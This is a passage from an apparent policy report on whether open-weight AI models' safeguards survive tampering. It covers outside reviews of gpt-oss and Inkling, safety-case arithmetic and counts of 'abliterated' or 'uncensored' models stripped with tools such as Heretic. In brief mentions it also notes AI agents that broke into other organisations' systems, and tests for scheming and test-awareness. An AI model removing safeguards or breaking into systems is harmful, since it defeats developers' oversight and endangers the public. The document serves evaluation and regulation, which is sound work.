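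Open models may soon reach this point in biology, or may have already. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that lag applied to biology, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. In cybersecurity, Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

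Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. They cited TAR as one example, but Qi and colleagues had already broken it.

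## Checks by outside evaluators

OpenAI designed the attack on gpt-oss, ran it, and then decided whether the results were good enough for release. Even an honest developer in that position can overlook a bug or stop searching too early. Outsiders can check a developer's work in several ways, which catch different mistakes:

| Check | What the evaluator does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
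|---|---|---|---|
| Method review | Reads the test plan, the data description and the reasoning | Tests of the wrong skill, missing attacks, conclusions that outrun the evidence | Bugs in the code |
| Re-run | Repeats the developer's tests | Coding errors, lucky seeds, faulty scoring | Attacks the developer never considered |
| Independent attack | Designs and runs new attacks | Weaknesses outside the developer's list | Attacks beyond the team's skill, time or budget |
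| Identity audit | Compares the tested files with the released ones | Late changes and mix-ups between versions | Every flaw in the tests themselves |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of large AI developers, notes that a method review cannot find errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. For example, nobody could have found the shuffling fault in TAR's attack code by reading the TAR paper. Re-running everything is expensive, so evaluators more often reproduce only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

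An identity audit takes the least work of these checks. The evaluator compares a cryptographic hash of the tested file with the hash of the public download. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Comparing the two models' answers is not enough, because rescaled weights can give identical answers and still relearn at a different speed. A developer that publishes several formats, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, needs a hash for each, and testers should attack each format.

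### METR's review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to "independently review and validate" its method of malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. According to METR, the draft's results and the transcripts came from attacks on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran its gpt-oss experiments, and METR read the published results afterwards. METR therefore checked the method but did not confirm any of the gpt-oss scores.

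OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each suggestion had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Much of METR's advice concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols. The earlier model o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. A mistake in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed the verdict on gpt-oss, and outside review clearly improved the evidence on this skill. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI re-ran all the models on a corrected version of the test because an earlier one had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also added training data in which o3 had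 inserted errors into protocols, and built the new test based on unpublished protocols.

OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of METR's 17. METR counts eight of its recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out more ability but only two of its six for additional tests.

The published counts of urgent recommendations are inconsistent. OpenAI reports that 12 of the 22 recommendations were urgent, while METR labelled six of its 17 as urgent. That would leave six urgent recommendations from the other reviewers, who made only five in total. OpenAI may have split or relabelled some, but readers cannot tell which reviewers made which recommendations.

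OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to run every test with a technique that picks the best of several attempts, but OpenAI expected little gain from this. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. The third was to compare refusals in open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would be uninformative.

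### The threshold that METR never saw

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High capability. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

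In the release argument *C* + *m* < *T*, METR could examine how OpenAI planned to measure *C* but could not see the threshold *T*. It therefore could not check whether the model was safely below the threshold or whether OpenAI had changed the threshold after seeing the scores. OpenAI could have solved this without publishing anything by giving the reviewers a dated copy of the thresholds before the tests began.

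SecureBio also tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss directly, using standard question sets, biological design tasks and manual attempts to get dangerous help. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, and that it scored about the same as o3 on average but was less reliable. The DeepSeek model had not been maliciously fine-tuned, and there was some doubt about how well its browsing tool worked.

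This result did not support the claim that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do. The deciding evidence on that marginal risk was OpenAI's own comparisons with open models released after SecureBio's assessment. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an outside team that fine-tuned gpt-oss itself before release.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for making the decision under internal rules and "without external oversight". Outsiders did see the evidence, so the criticism is too strong if it means that none did. But no account describes a reviewer with the power to delay the release. METR published its own account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the weights became public.

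### Inkling's four outside testers

Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

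These independent attacks covered a wider range of harms than the gpt-oss reviewers considered, but they are weak evidence about tampering. Thinking Machines lists its fine-tuning study separately from the outside testing. In the model card, it also separates "external testing" from the variants with suppressed refusals, and does not report that any outside organisation received those variants.

Of the four tests, FAR.AI's is the most likely to have included fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can be part of drawing out dangerous abilities. Without a statement that it did, readers should treat all four as tests of the model with its safeguards in place. A short table showing who had the weights, who could train them and who received the altered versions would settle this.

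### What a verifier needs

An outside team that wants to run its own tests of tamper resistance needs the final weights, or at least full control over a copy on the developer's machines. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information necessary and protecting weights and training data. That makes sense for a closed model. When a developer plans to publish the weights within weeks, commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them from testers, although an early leak would still prevent the developer from delaying or cancelling the release.

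The team also needs an undefended baseline. This model can be more dangerous than the one intended for release because it still has the knowledge that the developer removed, so it needs stricter security. With data filtering, the baseline may not exist, since the developer would have to pay for a second pretraining run to create it. In that case, the most a tester can reasonably expect is a smaller pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

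Testers who have the defence's code and data can design attacks specifically for it and find mistakes that no score would reveal, such as the overlap between RepNoise's test questions and its training data.

Computing power is affordable for some tests. One machine with eight H200 chips provides 2,688 chip-hours in two weeks, enough for 79 attacks of the same length as the longest one on the *Deep Ignorance* models. This would cost about $18,500 at the rental price used earlier. For a model ten times as large, the same amount would pay for about eight attacks.

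Independent worst-case capability tests are much harder to fund, since OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions. A developer could lend outside testers its chips and training software. Any bugs in that software would affect their tests, so they should first confirm that they can use it to break a defence that others have already broken.

Testers also need time to follow up what they find. Two or three weeks may be enough to re-run a developer's tests, but inventing an attack on an unfamiliar defence can take longer. If the launch date is fixed before testing begins, the developer has little time to act on a bad result.

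### Payment, selection and silence

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluators can avoid the strict ones, and an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, especially because there are few customers and losing one contract matters. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that qualified experts are scarce and that the field still lacks a sustainable way to fund assessments.

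*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes paying a red team large sums for successful attacks and hiring people who hold no shares in the company. The team's failure to break the safeguards is then stronger evidence that they work, because the team forgoes money by giving up. But the developer still decides whom to hire and what counts as a successful attack. A public body or an independent funder could choose the testers instead, and the developer could pay them.

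Control over publication can also distort the record. METR worked on gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a mention of differences between OpenAI's draft and published paper because drafts are confidential. The deleted mention was in METR's discussion of the criteria for High capability and concerned the point on which METR was least satisfied.

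The arrangement was not unusual, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve a later METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After an earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed several redactions, said that none affected the conclusions, and said the report was not intended as robust formal oversight. Readers should give such reports the same modest weight. A stronger agreement would let the developer remove trade secrets and hazardous details, while the evaluator kept the right to publish its verdict and say what kind of material was missing.

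Some details should stay private even when nobody has a commercial reason to hide them. An evaluator who finds a way to restore a model's knowledge of a pathogen can publish the type of attack, its cost and the resulting score, but withhold the training data and the answers. A second qualified team, perhaps in government, can check the confidential version. Keeping test questions secret also stops developers from training on them. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, the UK's institute kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

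Delayed disclosure works less well for open-weight models than for hosted ones. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an update from FAR.AI, reports that its team bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI mitigated the weakness before deployment. FAR.AI withheld further details for a disclosure period. If it had found such a flaw in an open-weight model after release, the delay would have given OpenAI time to warn people, but OpenAI could not have repaired the copies they had already downloaded.

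### Public attacks without a public release

The most demanding check would be to let anyone attack the model. For an open-weight model, that means publishing the weights, and a successful attack would then show that the release was a mistake. Developers have several partial substitutes for this check.

One way to let outsiders test a defence is to apply it to a model's knowledge of a harmless subject, such as medieval history, then publish the model and invite people to recover the facts. If someone recovered them with little effort, that would be strong evidence against the method. If nobody did, that would be weaker evidence that the method protects dangerous biology knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning works better on freshly taught facts, so the test must use facts the model learned in pretraining. These facts should also overlap with useful knowledge as much as dangerous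 biology overlaps with ordinary biology.

A developer could also open a smaller model with the same defence to public testing, since it may be too weak to give dangerous help even after a successful attack. The results may not carry over to the full-sized model, because larger models can take more effort to restore filtered knowledge to and can learn faster. Even retraining at the same size can change the outcome, as it did with TAR. A public test of a small model is best used to find flaws in the method, and private testers still have to attack the final weights.

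Bounties attract people a developer would not think to hire. An unclaimed reward of $50,000 suggests that nobody who knew about it, had suitable access and trusted the developer to pay could break the safeguard for much less. It does not show that breaking the safeguard costs $50,000, because skilled attackers may have been busy or had better uses for a working method. The developer should report how many people took part, what access they had and how long they worked.

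With staged access, a developer gradually gives more users access to a model before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues say this lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plan. Thinking Machines suggests monitored access, vetted users and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on the company's computers without receiving the weights. It recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage.

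Hosted fine-tuning is especially useful for outside evaluation because outsiders can try real fine-tuning attacks while the developer can still withdraw the model. But the service may restrict the training settings or the data, and customers usually cannot delete weights, rescale them or change activations. Even if thousands of customers fail to remove a safeguard this way, attacks such as abliteration, which need such access, remain untested. Vetted teams with full control of the model on the developer's own machines could test those attacks.

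### The UK institute's principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from reaching the system, and those that maintain protection over time.
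3. Gather evidence that they work, using outsiders either to produce it or to assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and give outsiders the written justification to criticise.

The requirements in the first step closely match the parts of a tamper-resistance claim. The institute also suggests publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary. Doing so would have made OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds easier to challenge.

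But an open-weight developer cannot carry out the whole list. Safeguards that keep attackers from reaching the system no longer apply, and the fourth step loses most of its protective value because a reassessment can reveal that a safeguard has failed, but the developer cannot repair the copies in use.

### A safety case built on attacker effort

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, show how a developer could turn such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about risk. Their example is a model that a company hosts. The safety case's main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold.

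The argument begins with a red team that tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils for a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards. Experts then estimate how many people attempt a large-scale attack each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. For each kind of access to AI:

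expected harm = *a* · *D* · average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, averaged over how long attackers are willing to persist. The safeguards enter through one equation:

*p*(useful time + evasion time, with safeguards) = *p*(useful time, without safeguards)

An attacker who spends 18 weeks getting past the safeguards and two weeks on the task itself has the same chance of success as an attacker who spends two weeks with an unprotected model. To estimate the harm the model adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected without the model from the harm expected with it.

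The whole calculation depends on the evasion time. Clymer and colleagues argue that the estimate is cautious, partly on the premise that red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novice attackers, and are well resourced and motivated. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

In an invented example, 50 people a year each spend 20 weeks on an attempt. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success. Each week in which an unprotected model is useful to them adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance. The developer will accept at most 0.1 additional successes a year.

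| Access to the model | Useful weeks out of 20 | Chance per attempt | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1% | 0.05 | – |
| Nine weeks of evasion per useful week | 2 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One week of evasion per useful week | 10 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A shared copy without safeguards | 20 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the red team reports that attackers must spend nine weeks evading safeguards for each week of useful access, the model passes. But if the team was slow and real attackers need only one week of evasion, the added risk is nine times the estimate and well over the threshold. Because the test was not cautious, the estimate does not bound the risk, and the claim that the risk is below the threshold is false. A reviewer could check every later inference and still miss this error.

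For a hosted model, other parts of the safety case can limit the damage. The red team keeps working after release, a bounty brings in new attacks, and the developer promises to correct the problem within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone found a method that defeated all the safeguards, so the developer would have had time to notice and restrict access.

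An open-weight developer has no such second chance. The safety case also assumes that the safeguards will stay in place because no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them, which is plainly untrue of downloadable weights. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions that a developer can instead argue that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards. This argument suits open models better, but it needs a worst-case capability test rather than an estimate of evasion time.

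A developer who still wants to rely on tamper resistance has to change the premise about how much effort evasion takes. Comparing the red team with an average novice is no longer useful, because once an expert shares an altered copy of the model, everyone else can evade the safeguards in almost no time.

In the example, let *q* be the chance that someone shares such a copy during the year, and suppose that the risk otherwise stays at the red team's estimate. The expected addition is then

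0.05 · (1 − *q*) + 0.95 · *q*

which passes the limit of 0.1 once *q* exceeds about 6%. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and nobody could estimate *q* to within a few percentage points. A red team's working hours help to show how difficult the first break would be, but *q* also depends on how many capable people will try and whether any of them will share the result.

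## What happens to models after release

The chance that someone will share a copy of an open-weight model without its safeguard is close to 100% if the safeguard is ordinary refusal training. People have published thousands of model versions with the refusals removed, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Nobody can say how likely this is for a new kind of safeguard.

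### Counting the modified models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found 8,608 matching repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) by 9 September 2025. To check the labels, Sokhansanj put 50 harmful requests to 20 of the modified models. These models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

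A search like this misses models whose descriptions do not mention the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore traced each model to the earlier models and datasets it came from, and trained a classifier on those links. The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards, including those that never had any. Their figures imply about 179 million downloads, and ten models account for nearly half of these. Several of the ten are ordinary releases, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no safeguards to remove. The total is therefore much better evidence of how easily people can get a model that does not refuse than of how often someone has broken a safeguard.

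In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) found 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original uncensored models, while 8,164 were compressed versions that other people had made to run on home computers. The rest were merged models and harmful datasets.

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's news report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), written for the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 models on the platform in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

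| Source | Date of count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, whether or not they ever had them |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match a list of search terms |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and datasets |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models |
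| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with certain tags |

Each row of the table counts something different, so the apparent fall by half in the spring of 2026 is not a real decline. Growth can only be seen within a single study. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months that followed.

The change coincided with the release of Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. Before Heretic, abliteration required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. People made the remaining originals, roughly 150 a month, in other ways or without naming a method, so production without Heretic had grown too. These figures are uncertain because 10a Labs classified the repositories with a single pass by a language model and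 did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

### How soon the first version appears

In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) writes that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models "within days of release". Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology. Sokhansanj's monthly counts fit this, with jumps that seem to follow major releases.

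The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" version advertised on Hugging Face. Someone had therefore posted it at most 18 days after the announcement, and at most a week after the weights were released if Moonshot published them on 4 November.

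An advertisement doesn't prove that the modified model works. The same account claims that its altered version of GLM-5.3, another leading Chinese model, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, but that is the seller's own figure. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which removed GLM-5.3's safeguards itself in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

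That is a small sum for what the attacker gets. In Anthropic's tests, as Vonk describes them, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded 56 times.

One person's modifications can also spread widely. 10a Labs found that a single account published 192 modified models, from which other people made about 1,800 compressed copies.

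### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. An older case from image generation involves a different safeguard, filtered training data. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on images from LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web images. A classifier had estimated the probability that each picture was sexually explicit, and Stability AI set the cut-off for exclusion at 0.1, which also removed many pictures that were probably harmless.

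Many users disliked the result. The filter had removed so many ordinary pictures of people that the model became worse at drawing them, as Stability AI later acknowledged. Users also complained that the model no longer imitated particular artists, but this had more to do with a new component for interpreting prompts. Filtering therefore only partly explains the poor reception.

About two weeks later, under pressure from its users, Stability AI released version 2.1. It had fine-tuned the existing model with the cut-off raised to 0.98, so that only the pictures with the highest classifier scores were excluded. Its aim was to improve pictures of people, not to enable pornography, but the developer was still the first to loosen the safeguard by fine-tuning.

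Volunteers also fine-tuned the 2.x models to restore nudity, but much of the community kept using and modifying version 1.5, which was free, had come out a month before 2.0, and had no such strict filter. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is therefore a poor test of how well filtering resists tampering, because few people who wanted sexual images had a reason to find out how much work it would take to restore the missing content.

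The case shows how little a filtered release achieves while an unfiltered predecessor remains in circulation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their finding doesn't distinguish between model versions, so it can't be attributed to the failure of one filter. But it does show that some people modify open models for harmful purposes, not only out of curiosity or for harmless fiction.

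Image models were also easier to modify than today's leading language models. Sokhansanj points out that image models tend to have far fewer parameters, so more people can run and retrain them at home.

### Downloads, users and harm

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the modified language models. This total doesn't show how many people used them, because a cloud server that downloads a model every morning adds 365 downloads a year for one user, and someone who downloads a model once and gives copies to fifty friends adds only one. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

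Software built on the models gives a little more evidence of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The monthly number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that makes models easy to install and run. So the supply and use of modified models can grow at different times and for different reasons.

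Evidence of actual harm is thinner. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and calls such evidence anecdotal. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational assistance. Those cases involve at least 11 tools, and the total isn't enough to determine how many depended on a model without safeguards, or what the attackers would have done without AI.

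Some of the demand for unrestricted models is also legitimate. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and Hadley considers open-weight models in general to be of considerable benefit. Counting modified models doesn't show which users are legitimate and which are dangerous, and developers can't tell either because the models run on private computers.

The public counts exclude modifications that nobody publishes. A criminal group or government that restores a model's knowledge of weapons has strong reasons to keep the result secret. This matters most for safeguards meant to stop serious attackers, because attackers with good data and a specialised goal are the least likely to upload their modified models to Hugging Face.

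### When nobody seems to break a safeguard

Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5% of the modified repositories Sokhansanj studied before March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, perhaps because of its specialised training for reasoning.

That is possible, but people may also have lost interest in Phi. Someone who wants an unrestricted writing partner or hacking assistant will pick the model that does the job best, so Phi's falling share could just mean that Qwen and Gemma had become more attractive. Attacking each model with the same methods and budget would distinguish the two explanations, which the number of uploads can't do.

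A lack of public breaks would be better evidence if many people had wanted to break the safeguard, been able to run the model, and known what to aim for. A prominent release with a clear claim about its safeguards might meet those conditions, but hardly any leading model has come with such a claim.

Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published a test of removing its own safeguards. This overlooks OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. But OpenAI did not claim that the model's refusals would survive tampering, so the people who later removed them did not disprove any claim OpenAI had made.

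According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

This claim is about what the model can do at release relative to other models. Press accounts of the announcement mention no attacker, budget or fine-tuning test. As of early December 2026, a leading open-weight model has a safeguard deeper than refusals, but no stated level of tamper resistance that an outsider could try to disprove.

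The "unrestricted" version that appeared in November doesn't show whether Moonshot's safeguard resists tampering either. If its maker only suppressed refusals, the model still lacks the data that Moonshot filtered out. To test the safeguard, someone would have to train the model on material about hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, so few people outside large companies could afford a serious attempt. If no one reports a successful attempt over the next few months, that would be weak evidence that the filtering works.

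It is still unclear whether filtering can work for computer security, so a good test of Kimi would be more useful than many more abliterated Llama models.

### What a developer could track

A developer can decide before release what to measure afterwards. The most useful measure would be the time until someone publishes a version that complies with harmful requests and remains about as capable as the original. The date of the first upload labelled "uncensored" is easier to find, but that model might barely work.

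If a safeguard removes knowledge, the developer would need to test modified versions of the model for that knowledge instead of counting refusals. The developer could download the most popular modified versions a week, a month and three months after release, repeat the capability tests it ran before release, and publish the results and the search terms used to find the versions. Using the same intervals and search terms for every release would let readers compare releases, which the existing counts don't allow.

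Casper and colleagues list research on provenance, or how to work out which model another came from, as a way to track models as they spread. Names and descriptions are not always enough to identify the original model. 10a Labs could not identify it for 6.3% of the repositories it found, and it did not cover private repositories or other hosting sites. Reports from users, security companies and the police could provide some of the missing information if the developer gives them somewhere to send reports and commits to publishing a summary.

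### What remains possible after a break

After someone breaks a model's safeguards, the developer can ask hosting sites to remove the altered copies. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other altered versions of the model stayed up, including one from the same account.

10a Labs suggests that acting against the people who repackage models would have more effect than acting against those who first modify them, because three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says copies of its work still circulate elsewhere. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told NPR he was working to keep the tool available if platforms began removing abliterated models.

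Takedowns may work better for the largest models, because someone who can't run a three-trillion-parameter model at home has to rent access from a company that can. Hadley proposes that such companies check customers who run stripped models at scale. This would slow down casual users but do little against a group with its own hardware or a company in a country that doesn't enforce the rule.

The developer can also publish a corrected model, which helps only customers who want the safeguards. It can warn the people most at risk, for example by telling software companies which flaws the stripped model can find, so that they can fix them first. And it can publicly withdraw its claim about the safeguard and hold back any later model that relies on the same method. The developer fully controls only this last step, which protects people only from unreleased models.

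## How regulators can weigh the claim

A regulator who wants to keep a poorly protected model out of circulation has to act before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies afterwards. The main European and American rules now require or encourage developers of the most capable models to assess their safeguards. None of these rules specifies how much tampering a safeguard must withstand, so officials have to judge each developer's evidence.

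### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers who release a model under a free licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, unless the model poses systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

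The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The release plan matters for open weights because separate filters can't count towards the requirement.

The Code ties the amount of testing to how much the developer relies on the safeguard. A developer needs little evidence that its safeguards last if its model would pose little risk without them, but if its case for release depends on them, it has to test them in depth, including with fine-tuning attacks. Its testers must then be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests are weak, the model's abilities later improve or someone gets around the safeguards.

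The developer reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. The report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. It also has to describe each safeguard's limitations and the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept an interim report with the developer's reasons for release and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, including the full test results. If the model is open-weight, the AI Office could therefore receive those results three weeks after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

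The Code also requires outside evaluators for new models, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer searched and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its activations and gradients. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

The Code sets no attack budget or failure threshold for tampering. It is much more exact about the theft of unreleased weights, for which it describes attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A group prepared to spend that much on stealing weights would presumably spend as much on altering weights it could download for free. The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $234 to run, so assuming the same attacker for tampering would raise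 the standard enormously, even if most of the €1 million went to salaries.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

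The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. A team of 36 can read and question developers' reports, but it could hardly design new attacks for every major open-weight release.

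The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, lists their subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. Press accounts mention no request about whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive tampering.

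In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a serious threat to a company that hosts its own model. For an open-weight model, the Commission could order the developer and hosting sites to stop distributing it, but it could not delete copies on private computers.

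### NIST's draft guidance

The nearest American equivalent to the Code's testing rules is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and unfinished. NIST took comments on this second draft until March 2025, and a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still describes it as a draft.

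Several of its recommendations apply well to open-weight models. Developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. A red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and should find the lowest level of access at which it succeeds, up to direct access to the weights. If the team has less time or expertise than real attackers, the developer can compensate by making its task easier, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can afford to imitate a well-funded attacker. Few developers have tested safeguards this way.

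The draft also recommends a margin of safety for what attackers will learn after release. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a safeguard that should still cost $20,000 to break in three years has to cost $160,000 to break today. The developer of a hosted model could start with a smaller margin and strengthen the safeguard later, but an open-weight developer has to provide the whole margin at release.

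The draft's example mitigations include training that makes safeguards harder to remove, along with refusal training, unlearning and data filtering. The draft doesn't specify which of these deserves more trust or what any of them should withstand. It warns that once weights are widely available, the options for withdrawing a model are "severely limited".

### California and New York

California's legislature came closest to regulating tampering directly. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their derivatives from enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, and to explain how their tests dealt with modifications made after training.

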